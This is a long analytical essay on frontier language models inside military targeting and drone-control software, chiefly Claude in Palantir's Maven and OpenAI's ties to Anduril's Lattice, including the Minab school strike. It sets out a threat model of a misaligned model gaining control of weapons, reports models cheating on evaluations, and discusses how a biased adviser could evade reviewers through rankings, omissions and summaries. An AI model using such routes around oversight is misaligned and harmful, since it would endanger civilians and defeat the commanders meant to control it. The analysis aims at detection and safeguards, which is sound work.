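# Frontier AI models in military command and autonomy software as a route to weapons control

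## How a weapon gets its orders, and where an AI model could sit

Much of the work leading up to a military strike is done with software, which since 2024 has begun to include frontier models. Frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT models and Google's Gemini, are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and are usually built around a large language model. Their makers supply them to the Pentagon directly and to defence firms, above all Palantir, which sells software for combining and reading intelligence data, and Anduril, which builds drones and the software that runs them. Those two firms have led the growth in Pentagon AI contracts, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

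Militaries want frontier AI models because they are fast and can get through more material than any staff could. One worry is that a model could develop aims its makers never intended and use its place inside a military to turn weapons to those aims. How far that is possible depends mostly on what each program passes to the others and at what points a person has to agree.

### One strike, step by step

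US forces break an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and call the sequence the kill chain. In an invented, simplified example, an enemy missile launcher has parked under trees beside a road, and a headquarters some distance away has surveillance drones in the air and armed drones ready to launch.

A surveillance drone films the road. Sensor-processing software, often a computer-vision model that can do little except label images, marks a shape in the video as a probable launcher. An intelligence analyst looks at the frame and agrees or disagrees ("find"). Command software gathers sensor data, shows commanders the battlefield and passes orders to units and weapons. It displays the sighting alongside any other information the headquarters has about that spot, perhaps a radar return or an intercepted radio call, and the analyst determines what the object is and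 exactly where it is ("fix"). Because the launcher may drive away, an operator orders a drone to follow it ("track"). The drone can fly itself using autonomy software, which lets drones and other vehicles navigate, coordinate with others and carry out tasks on their own.

The decision to attack comes at the "target" step. The command software lists the weapons within reach and suggests one. A targeting officer chooses, a military lawyer checks the choice against the rules for the operation, and a commander with the authority to strike approves or rejects it. At "engage", the order goes to the crew of an armed drone, and the autonomy software flies the aircraft to the launcher. Once the operator consents, the weapon's fire control (the hardware and software that aim, arm and release it) carries out the strike. At "assess", a drone films the wreckage, and an analyst uses more image software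 to decide whether the launcher needs a second strike. One program can already span most of these steps. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders picking both a target and the force to strike it by clicking on a single screen in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which has included Claude since late 2024.

### Advising, operating, writing

A frontier model can sit on this chain as an adviser, an operator or an author of code. As an adviser, it gives its output to a person, and might summarise the intercepted radio calls or rank the launcher against forty other targets. As an operator, it sends its output to a machine. For example, a commander types that six drones should search the ridge, and the model turns the sentence into six sets of orders for the autonomy software. As an author, it writes code that an engineer uses for the video labelling, the route planner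 or even fire control. That code runs in a strike months later, without the model.

The checks between the model and the weapon depend on the model's role. When the model advises, a person decides whether to act on its suggestion. When it operates a system, its orders must pass any limits the receiving software enforces, such as a map of areas where a drone may not fire. When it writes code, reviewers and testers can check the code before it is used, but that code may be what enforces the limits.

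Advising seems to be the furthest along. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that Maven has run mostly on computer vision and added frontier models only recently, and it questions how soon the US military can bring AI into physical autonomous systems. But the line between advising and operating is not sharp, because developers now turn models into agents by connecting them to tools, so that they can carry out a task in many steps without a prompt for each. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) forecasts that militaries will adopt agents over the next few years, for work ranging from logistics to offensive cyber operations.

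### In the loop and on the loop

People usually describe human control in terms of "the loop". A person in the loop must approve each engagement before it happens. A person on the loop supervises and can stop engagements that the machine starts. If neither applies, people are out of the loop. The commander who approved the strike on the launcher was in the loop. If the commander had instead approved destroying any launcher in that valley for the next two hours, and the armed drones had then picked their own targets, the commander would have been on the loop at best.

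DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should drop these terms. One of his complaints is that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, and on the loop if it is managing the speed. The same ambiguity affects the Air Force's planned drone wingmen, which will carry out "plays" called by a human pilot. More important here is his complaint that "in the loop" sets no threshold for how good the person's involvement has to be, so it includes someone who clicks "approve" without looking.

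Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in an April 2026 paper on military AI that on-the-loop supervision tends to decay into rubber-stamping as operators come to trust a machine that works faster than they can think. The group wants Congress to guarantee a human at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. Five seconds is probably enough to stop an obvious mistake, but it isn't enough to check that a target identified as a launcher really is one.

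Long before language models, air-defence systems such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot could fire at missiles and aircraft without a person approving each shot. But, as Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses, those systems follow explicit rules that engineers wrote and can trace afterwards. Modern models learn their behaviour from data, and their developers cannot fully predict it. The older systems can make terrible mistakes, but they cannot acquire an aim that nobody gave them, as a modern model might.

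### Misalignment, and five conditions for a catastrophe

A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. A model has an aim in this sense if its behaviour steers steadily towards some outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way, whether or not the model is conscious or malicious. Models can become misaligned because training shapes them only indirectly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is describing his own company's product, says in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the process is closer to growing something than to building it.

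Mild forms of unintended behavior are common in frontier models. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported in July that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on the hardest tasks set by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, involved cheating (CNAS, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to. Cheating on a test is far from seeking control of drones, which would require an aim that persists over many sessions and concerns the use of force. But the results do show that developers cannot yet reliably give models the aims they intend.

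For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe by directing weapons from inside, five things must all be true:

1. The model sits in the path to the weapon, so that its advice, orders or code affect what the weapon does.
2. The model is misaligned.
3. It can change what the weapon fires at.
4. Nobody notices in time.
5. The weapons it reaches are so numerous, and so hard to take back, that people cannot recover control.

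Since all five conditions must hold, one reliable barrier anywhere blocks the route. The conditions are probably not independent, because a war gives commanders reasons to connect models to more weapons, let them do more, and check them less, all at once. The chance that all five hold is therefore probably higher than if they were independent, when even odds on each, for example, would give only about 3%. Nobody has good numbers for the individual chances. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) estimates how smaller wars might affect several kinds of catastrophe, but it does not break the risk of losing control over AI into parameters, on the ground that the result would be false precision.

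The condition about numbers and recall matters because a lasting loss of control needs weapons that keep working after people have understood what is happening. A model that sent one missile into the wrong building would have done something terrible, but people would then switch it off. A drone with a half-hour battery is a danger for half an hour unless someone, or an automated depot, recharges and rearms it.

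### Error, misuse and hacking

A strike on the wrong target can also come from an ordinary model error rather than misalignment. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. Realistic testing can catch such errors because a model that is only mistaken does not behave differently when it is being watched. A misaligned model might, which is the practical reason to distinguish the two.

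In misuse, the model follows the instructions of a person with harmful aims. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a leader with exclusive access to advanced AI who develops autonomous weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei fears in his essay that rogue states could command a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones."

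An outsider could also break in by feeding a system corrupted data or taking over a control link. Such attacks can overlap with misalignment, since an enemy who plants a hidden aim in a model's training data produces a misaligned model, and a misaligned model running elsewhere might do the hacking. The route examined here differs in that the armed forces installed the model themselves and gave it access.

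### Who believes in this route, and who doesn't

Before the contracts were signed, Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* that sufficiently capable AI could defeat the combined forces of the world, leaving everyone dead, enslaved or forcibly contained, if for whatever reason that became its goal. He deliberately left the question of why it would have that goal for later.

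Amodei argues that although software has no body, it could take control of existing robotic machinery, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the building of more. He rejects the view that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, and he distrusts tidy theories that the way models are trained leads them to seek power. He argues instead that models pick up many strange behaviours, that some fraction of these will be persistent and destructive, and that tests may not reveal them. This supports a real risk without relying on a particular account of how it would happen, but it gives little indication of how large the risk is.

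Kempkey and colleagues describe the scenario that comes closest to the five conditions. They imagine states in prolonged wars rushing AI systems into command, logistics and intelligence, then widening what those systems may do. Military data lets a misaligned system build an accurate picture of its surroundings, the power to issue commands lets it act, and the lack of human approval lets warning signs go unseen. Outsiders may then be unable to stop it because they lack information from the war zone, cannot trace the harm to the AI, or have no access or jurisdiction to shut it down. They call this the most speculative part of their paper and offer the counter-argument that commanders whose mistakes can lose battles may prefer a predictable system to a clever one.

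In CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), Withers, Kim and Chiu treat alignment as a national security problem, though they see great promise in using the models for intelligence and planning. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI would not need to force its way into decisions about war, because people are giving it a role in them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the most sweeping claim, that kill switches can control ordinary weapons but a sufficiently advanced general AI might recognise the switch as an obstacle and get round it. Such a system would be far more capable than a model that cheats on coding tests, and the claim does not rule out a switch that software cannot reach.

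The best-known sceptical case is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They argue that organisations do not hand consequential decisions to a system until it has performed reliably on lesser ones, and that existing institutional controls put several layers between a misaligned model and disaster. They treat models that deceive their testers as an engineering problem. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that it is uncertain whether the true risk is anything other than zero. But they exclude military AI because of its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Their argument therefore needs extra support before it covers weapons, especially since a war might cut short the period in which a system proves itself on lesser decisions.

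Other sceptics focus on the hardware. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns about AI in cyberwarfare, partly by arguing that weapons platforms are the easier problem, since physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm even from strategic weapons. A reader who replied to the scenario post *Stuxnet, Not Skynet* argued that if people keep control of the dangerous machines, the story never reaches the step where the AI kills everyone. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an OpenAI researcher was glad that the company's Pentagon contract bars the use of its models to direct lethal autonomous weapons, but doubted that a model in the cloud could realistically power a killer drone anyway. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at CNAS, expects the pace of combat to push people out of the loop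 eventually, but told Rodriguez in an interview that this would take decades.

These objections are good where the barrier is physical or the model has no connection to the weapon, but they are much weaker where "human control" means that a person approves what the software shows on the screen.

### Why an adviser could still matter

A model that only advises cannot fire a weapon, and US policy relies on this. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways say such systems are neglected because of a flawed presumption that a human still makes the decision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against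 Iraq, distinguishes AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it.

That line is sensible on paper, but speed blurs it. Task & Purpose confirmed a sworn declaration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said AI was used in the Iran war to help strike 2,000 distinct targets with more than 2,000 munitions within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. Many officers worked in parallel, and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets in advance, so three minutes is not the time anyone spent on a review. Still, the pace suggests there is little room for a second look when the list is long and the software is usually right.

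An AI model that advises people also affects which targets they see. A reviewer can catch a false entry on a target list but won't see a launcher that the model omits, or ranks forty-first when the staff have time for only thirty. Checking the model's recommendation against a summary that the same model wrote adds almost no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards because they share a component, a supplier or a source of information.

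A model that can only advise needs a person to agree to every shot, and it has to make each bad target look plausible to people who may hold other evidence. It could skew a campaign, or make a crisis worse by hiding reassuring reports, but it doesn't appear able to gain lasting control of large numbers of weapons.

### Main partnerships since 2024

- Late 2024: Anthropic's Claude becomes part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, by Klare's account.
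- December 2024: OpenAI and Anduril announce a partnership on defence against drones.
- July 2025: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI sign on to develop AI for Pentagon missions, as reported by Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.
- Late February 2026: the Pentagon announces a break with Anthropic and, hours later, OpenAI strikes a deal, according to the column *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?* (2026).
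- 31 August 2026: xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT join Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.
- 8 September 2026: The Intercept publishes records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which it had sued to obtain, in Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.
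- 11 September 2026: the Pentagon is close to moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models, with October as the target, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

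## Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the best-documented case of a frontier model advising the people who choose targets. Palantir built the software platform out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using computer vision to sort drone footage. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it pulled out after employees protested, and Palantir then became the main industrial partner. Below, "Maven" means the platform.

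Much of what outsiders know about Maven comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The explainer draws on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. It reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, infers roughly 80,000 a year later. By March 2026 every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in each region) used the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

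### From data feed to strike order

Maven starts by bringing data together. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, by Manson's count, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Before Maven, analysts moved between terminals that did not share formats, sometimes carrying printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Those figures are his recollection, but nobody seems to dispute the general picture.

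Computer-vision models then search the imagery and draw a yellow box on the user's screen around anything that looks like a target. Some automation is hard to avoid because there is so much imagery. The technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that volume, analysts who check every yellow box still can't check all the ground outside the boxes.

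The detections appear on a map, together with the positions of friendly forces and civilians. When a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft, ships or launchers that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same platform. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this work used to take eight or nine systems. By September he was saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Staff now make fewer errors copying data between systems, but they have also lost several chances to notice a mistake in one system because it might have conflicted with the record in another.

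### Where the language model sits

Claude reached Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects the company's software to language models from outside suppliers. Commercial customers choose a model from a catalogue, but Maven runs on classified networks. Claude became the first frontier model available on those networks after Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership in November 2024. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, later complained that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor.

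According to CSIS, Palantir's documents list three tools built on AIP. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask the model about them. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can access an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people build and release functions that call a language model, without writing code. An analyst using Threads reads the model's answers directly, but a Logic function can presumably run inside a routine process and affect its output each time, which makes it easier to forget that a model is involved.

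Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts think through what an enemy intends and how to respond. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 describes detections from drone sensors going into Maven and then to an AIP agent, which suggested next steps. So the language model mostly works on what other software has already labelled. *AI in Iran*, a sceptical analysis by the defence market-research firm Forecast International, notes that Claude does not do the object detection.

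### One target through the system

The table uses the parked missile launcher from the earlier example to show how the work is divided. It combines CSIS's account of the platform with Forecast International's outline of the ordinary US targeting process. The word "may" marks places where public accounts leave the model's part uncertain.

| Step | Language model | Other software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
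| Gather data | No known part | Collects feeds and puts them on one map | Decide where to point the sensors |
| Detect | No known part | Computer vision boxes a possible launcher | An analyst accepts or rejects the label |
| Identify | Answers questions about reports; looks for patterns in past detections | Shows radar, imagery and intercepts side by side | An analyst decides what the object is |
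| List and rank | May sort the launcher against other targets | Holds the target database and the no-strike list of places such as schools | Intelligence staff maintain both lists |
| Match a weapon | May draft a course of action | Ranks units by time, distance and fuel; estimates blast | A specialist called a weaponeer picks the munition |
| Approve | May help with the legal check | Displays the package | A lawyer advises and the commander decides |
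| Order | No known part | Sends the order to the unit | A user gives the order; a crew carries it out |
| Assess | May read damage reports and help draft the next list | Supplies new imagery | Analysts judge the result |

Sensors detect the launcher and a crew fires at it, both without the model. The model works between those steps, on material that people read before they decide. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists many of the same tasks as AI-enabled and says the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. The right-hand column therefore shows how the process should run, which may not be how every strike ran.

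### What the numbers measure

The most quoted figure is that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the platform. The figure doesn't show how many of those targets Maven found, how many planners had listed years earlier, or how many were the right ones. The pace also dropped. Klare cites a White House count of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or a third of the opening rate. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs Central Command, was telling Washington that the designated targets had mostly run out, according to an Axios report cited in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The slower pace and the shortage of targets are both consistent with US forces having worked partly from a prepared list on the first day.

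A second figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. However, an exercise is easier than a war, and a cell can match another's output without matching its accuracy. Claude also contributed little or nothing to the result, since it reached classified networks only in November 2024.

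Such a cut in staff could leave much less time for checking. If 20 people each work a twelve-hour shift on 1,000 targets, each target gets about 14 minutes of one person's time, for everything from confirming the label to choosing the weapon. With 2,000 people, each target would get 24 hours. Central Command had far more than 20 people on the job, so this isn't an estimate of what happened in Iran. But the labour saved has to come out of the time people spend on each target, some of which was spent on checks.

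The only figure for language models alone is weaker evidence. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published how the official arrived at the fivefold figure or which steps of targeting it covers.

### How much Claude mattered

The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises two press reports from the first days of the war. The Washington Post reported that Maven, which includes Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian added that the system recommends weapons based on stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Klare similarly writes that commanders could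 ask the combined system for lists of targets such as radar stations or senior commanders and have it rank them by strategic importance.

Forecast International thinks this gives Claude too much credit. It cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who describes Claude as coordinating Maven's other modules at a high level, and the historian Kevin Baker, who points out that the software for fusing data and assessing damage is older than language models. On this view, Maven would still run without Claude, but its users would do more steps by hand. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

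The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Most of the press claims are about "the system", and Maven does suggest and rank targets. Claude could have affected which target a commander hit first without finding any targets itself, if someone asked it to sort the list. That influence is hard to measure from outside, and the Pentagon has not published any record of what officers asked Claude or how often they followed its answers.

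Claude was removed from Maven after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but this makes little difference to the question of misalignment, because whichever model runs in AIP sees the same data and advises the same people. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the military had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Sankar has a commercial reason to say that Palantir's product works with any model. Even if he is right, his remark shows only that one model can replace another, not that Maven works as well without one. The Washington Post had earlier reported that commanders depended on the system so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw.

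### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles and 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts of the dead go as high as about 175. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November, so the account of how the strike happened relies on satellite images and officials who spoke anonymously.

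The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. The New York Times compared satellite images and found that a fence had gone up between the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances and a sports field had been added, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's record still coded the building as a military target, and officers at Central Command used that record to produce the strike coordinates. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. That conclusion fits the leaks, and the missiles apparently hit the coordinates they were given.

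Several people could have caught the outdated entry. Officers are supposed to refresh old entries with new imagery. The Intercept (2026) quoted one description of the proper procedure, which is to corroborate with other intelligence and observe the target and nearby civilians as close to real time as possible. The database also carried automatic warnings that the intelligence was out of date. Three sources told CNN that repeated warnings went unheeded for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Harici, a Turkish outlet relaying the same investigation, adds that a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval, which would mean that a senior officer approved this one.

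According to EconoTimes' summary of a later Bloomberg investigation, Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and work on proposed target lists that once took hours took minutes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in an openly partisan newsletter, relays more of the investigation, though its headline goes further than the evidence. By that account, an analyst noticed the school in 2019 but logged it in a system that was not connected to the main database. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence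 its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

In March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Bloomberg's account doesn't really contradict them. The false entry arose because a person failed to update a record, and reliance on the software seems to be one of several reasons it went uncorrected. None of the accounts of the inquiry blames Claude or suggests that the error was deliberate. The case is relevant to misalignment only because it shows how far a false target can get through this process without anyone trying to advance it.

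### Whether people check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with less scrutiny than one would give a colleague's. Much of the commentary on Iran consists of warnings about it, based on informed opinion rather than measurement. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, feared that approval could become "a mere formality", and David Leslie of Queen Mary University of London warned of "cognitive off-loading", where the person deciding feels detached from the consequences because a machine did the thinking.

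Most measurements of automation bias come from outside the military. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. The group without the aid did better at monitoring. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. The close equivalents in targeting are missing a launcher that the software didn't flag and accepting a school that it wrongly listed as a target. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and the effect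 levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Trained targeting officers may behave differently from these members of the public, but the result suggests that a short course in AI could be worse than none.

Nobody has published how long officers in Iran spent on each target. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that the window for reviewing intelligence is "exceedingly small" but gave no figure. The best-known figure comes from another war. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine quoted an intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a militant by a system called Lavender, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military replied that its analysts examine each target independently. One anonymous officer's account is weak evidence of how an army works, but it shows that a step called human approval can be that short.

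### What a misaligned adviser could change

The public evidence suggests that the model in AIP could not write coordinates into a weapon. If it had its own preferences about which strikes should happen, it would have to influence them through the material that people read in the middle of the chain. Some of that material is much easier to check than the rest.

Weapon options are the easiest output to check, because another program can recompute time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS's description also suggests that an ordinary algorithm ranks the options. A ranking of targets by "strategic importance" is harder to check because it has no right answer to compare against. If a model moved a command post from fifth place to thirtieth, an officer who noticed would probably put it down to a difference of judgement. Only a consistent bias across hundreds of lists would be significant, and finding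 it would require keeping all the lists and studying them together.

Summaries fall somewhere in between. An officer who asks Threads for the main points of forty reports may never open the one that mentions children at the gate. Checking a summary is easy if each sentence links to its source, but people hardly ever follow the links when the list is long and the last two hundred summaries were fine.

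Omission is the hardest to catch because a launcher missing from a list leaves nothing to examine. The Minab error, by contrast, came to light because it left a ruined school, which journalists, satellite companies and UN investigators could all examine. If the enemy later fires the missing launcher, staff will ask why they missed it, but they often miss launchers for innocent reasons.

A misaligned model in Maven would, however, face some real obstacles. It answers separate questions from many users, so it would have to carry out any scheme without one continuous view of the campaign. Copies of the same model might lean the same way without communicating, but they could not easily adapt to each other. The model also can't control which other evidence an officer has seen, and it would have to avoid contradicting a target database, a no-strike list and imagery that it did not produce. In the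 Minab case, people overrode the database's own warnings, which shows the weakness of that last obstacle, but overriding them took a senior officer's decision and left a trail that sources could later describe to reporters.

Several measures that need no new science would make exposure more likely. Staff could work a random sample of targets from the raw intelligence, without the model, and compare the results. They could plant entries they know to be wrong and check whether the model's summaries mention the problem, although a misaligned model might recognize the test. They could also put the same question to a model from a different company. This would reveal a bias specific to one model, but two models using the same outdated record would probably both identify the school as a naval building. Palantir's new re-review function has the same limitation if it runs on the same data. It is more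 limited still if it runs on the same model, because it could share that model's bias.

The remaining check is to look at what the strike hit. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies more in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than in whether a human or a machine decided. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of the Minab damage assessment took less than a week and pointed to US responsibility, but commanders held off for months on ordering the standard third stage, a review of the intelligence. According to Klare, Maven can itself read damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. If a language model does that reading, the same model helps choose the targets and then helps judge the results, and people could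 mistake a bias in its advice for feedback from the battlefield.

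## OpenAI models in Anduril's Lattice and in drone-swarm control

Officers read Claude's output in Maven and can doubt it, but when a model turns a commander's speech into drone orders, its output goes to another program, which will act on any order in the right format. OpenAI has moved towards this kind of work twice, through a partnership with Anduril in December 2024 and through a Pentagon competition in 2026 for software that lets one person direct many drones by voice. Anduril's published instructions for outside developers connecting their own drones and sensors to its Lattice platform give a good view of what such orders contain.

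### How Lattice represents objects

Lattice combines command software with autonomy software. It puts feeds from radars, cameras and vehicles on one shared map and sends orders to the machines on that map. Every object is a record that Anduril calls an entity. In Anduril's *Entities overview*, a friendly drone or radar is an "asset", and anything that sensors follow but friendly forces do not control, such as a truck, a person or a bird, is a "track". A shape drawn on the map, such as an airfield or a control zone, is a "geo-entity". A record can include a disposition, such as friendly or neutral, and a field for marking the entity as a threat or a high-value target.

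In Lattice, the missile launcher under the trees would be a track. Its record might be incomplete, and Anduril tells developers to write code that handles missing data. Places can also be missing from the map. If nobody has drawn the nearby village, an order for the drones to avoid it has no shape to refer to.

### How an order reaches a drone

An order in Lattice is a "task", a structured record with fixed fields. Anduril's *Tasks overview* lists the required ones: a description, a specification that sets the objective and its parameters, a version number, and a note of who created the task and who last changed it. Each drone publishes a catalogue of the task types it can perform, and Lattice sends it nothing else. (Anduril calls anything that accepts tasks an "agent". The term covers drones and even people, and has nothing to do with AI agents.)

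Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*, an older guide, shows the standard task types field by field. An area search takes an objective, a list of participating drones, and zones that the drones must stay inside or outside. A "Strike" task takes a target, the type and number of munitions, limits on the release altitude, and a desired moment of impact. Scouting and striking therefore use the same channel and much the same format. An unarmed drone can't be given a strike order because its task catalogue doesn't include one. But according to Anduril's *Listen for tasks*, an operator, or a program with the right access, can edit the catalogue. Editing it wouldn't arm an unarmed drone, but it could open an armed drone that someone had restricted to searching to strike orders.

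An operator usually picks a drone on the screen, chooses a task and a target, and presses "Execute Task". Lattice then sends the task to the drone, which reports its progress. The stages in Anduril's *Lifecycle* run from receipt through "will comply" to executing, and then to done or failed. The drone's software can also reject a task it can't perform. An interceptor would presumably get its orders the same way.

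The operator approves by pressing that button, but Lattice doesn't strictly require it. According to Anduril's *CreateTask*, a task's author can be a person or a service. Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* includes sample programs that create a task without a button. One enters a service as the author, and another enters a person's email address. These samples are tutorials, and a deployed system presumably checks the author against a login and may require more approvals before a weapon fires. Even so, Lattice accepts orders from people and programs in the same form, so each customer has to decide whether a person must press anything.

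Lattice can immediately cancel a task that has not yet gone out. Otherwise it passes the request to the drone, whose software may refuse. In Anduril's sample refusal, the reason is that the task is already active. The older *Lifecycle* page said the drone would stop immediately. Refusing can be reasonable, since stopping halfway through a landing could be worse than finishing. But an operator who is on the loop is supposed to be able to stop an engagement, and here that depends on code written by the drone's builder. Anduril's *Integrate an agent* also warns that Lattice does not wait for a drone to confirm receipt, so a drone with a dropped connection may miss a task without anyone noticing. Cancellations travel over the same link, so they could be missed in the same way.

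### What OpenAI and Anduril agreed

In *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, an announcement carried by ASDNews, the two companies said they aimed to improve how counter-drone systems detect, assess and respond to aerial threats in real time. They planned to train models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and to "explore" how the models could quickly combine urgent data, reduce operators' workload and improve their understanding of the situation. They promised robust oversight but did not describe it.

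Most of that work is advisory. A tired operator could plausibly use a language model to identify which three of thirty tracks deserve attention and why. Language models are a poor fit for steering an interceptor in its last seconds because specialised guidance software is faster and more predictable.

It is unclear what the partnership has fielded since, though Lattice itself has spread. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, had already picked it to coordinate drones under Replicator, a programme to field thousands of uncrewed systems, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy* (2024). In November 2025 the Army chose Lattice as its next fire-control platform against drones. OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025), a machine-written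 summary in an incident database, describes a demonstration at Yuma Proving Ground in which Lattice "autonomously" detected, tracked and neutralised drones. It does not specify whether a person approved each shot. It also does not mention OpenAI, and the spread of Lattice is not evidence that OpenAI's models have spread with it.

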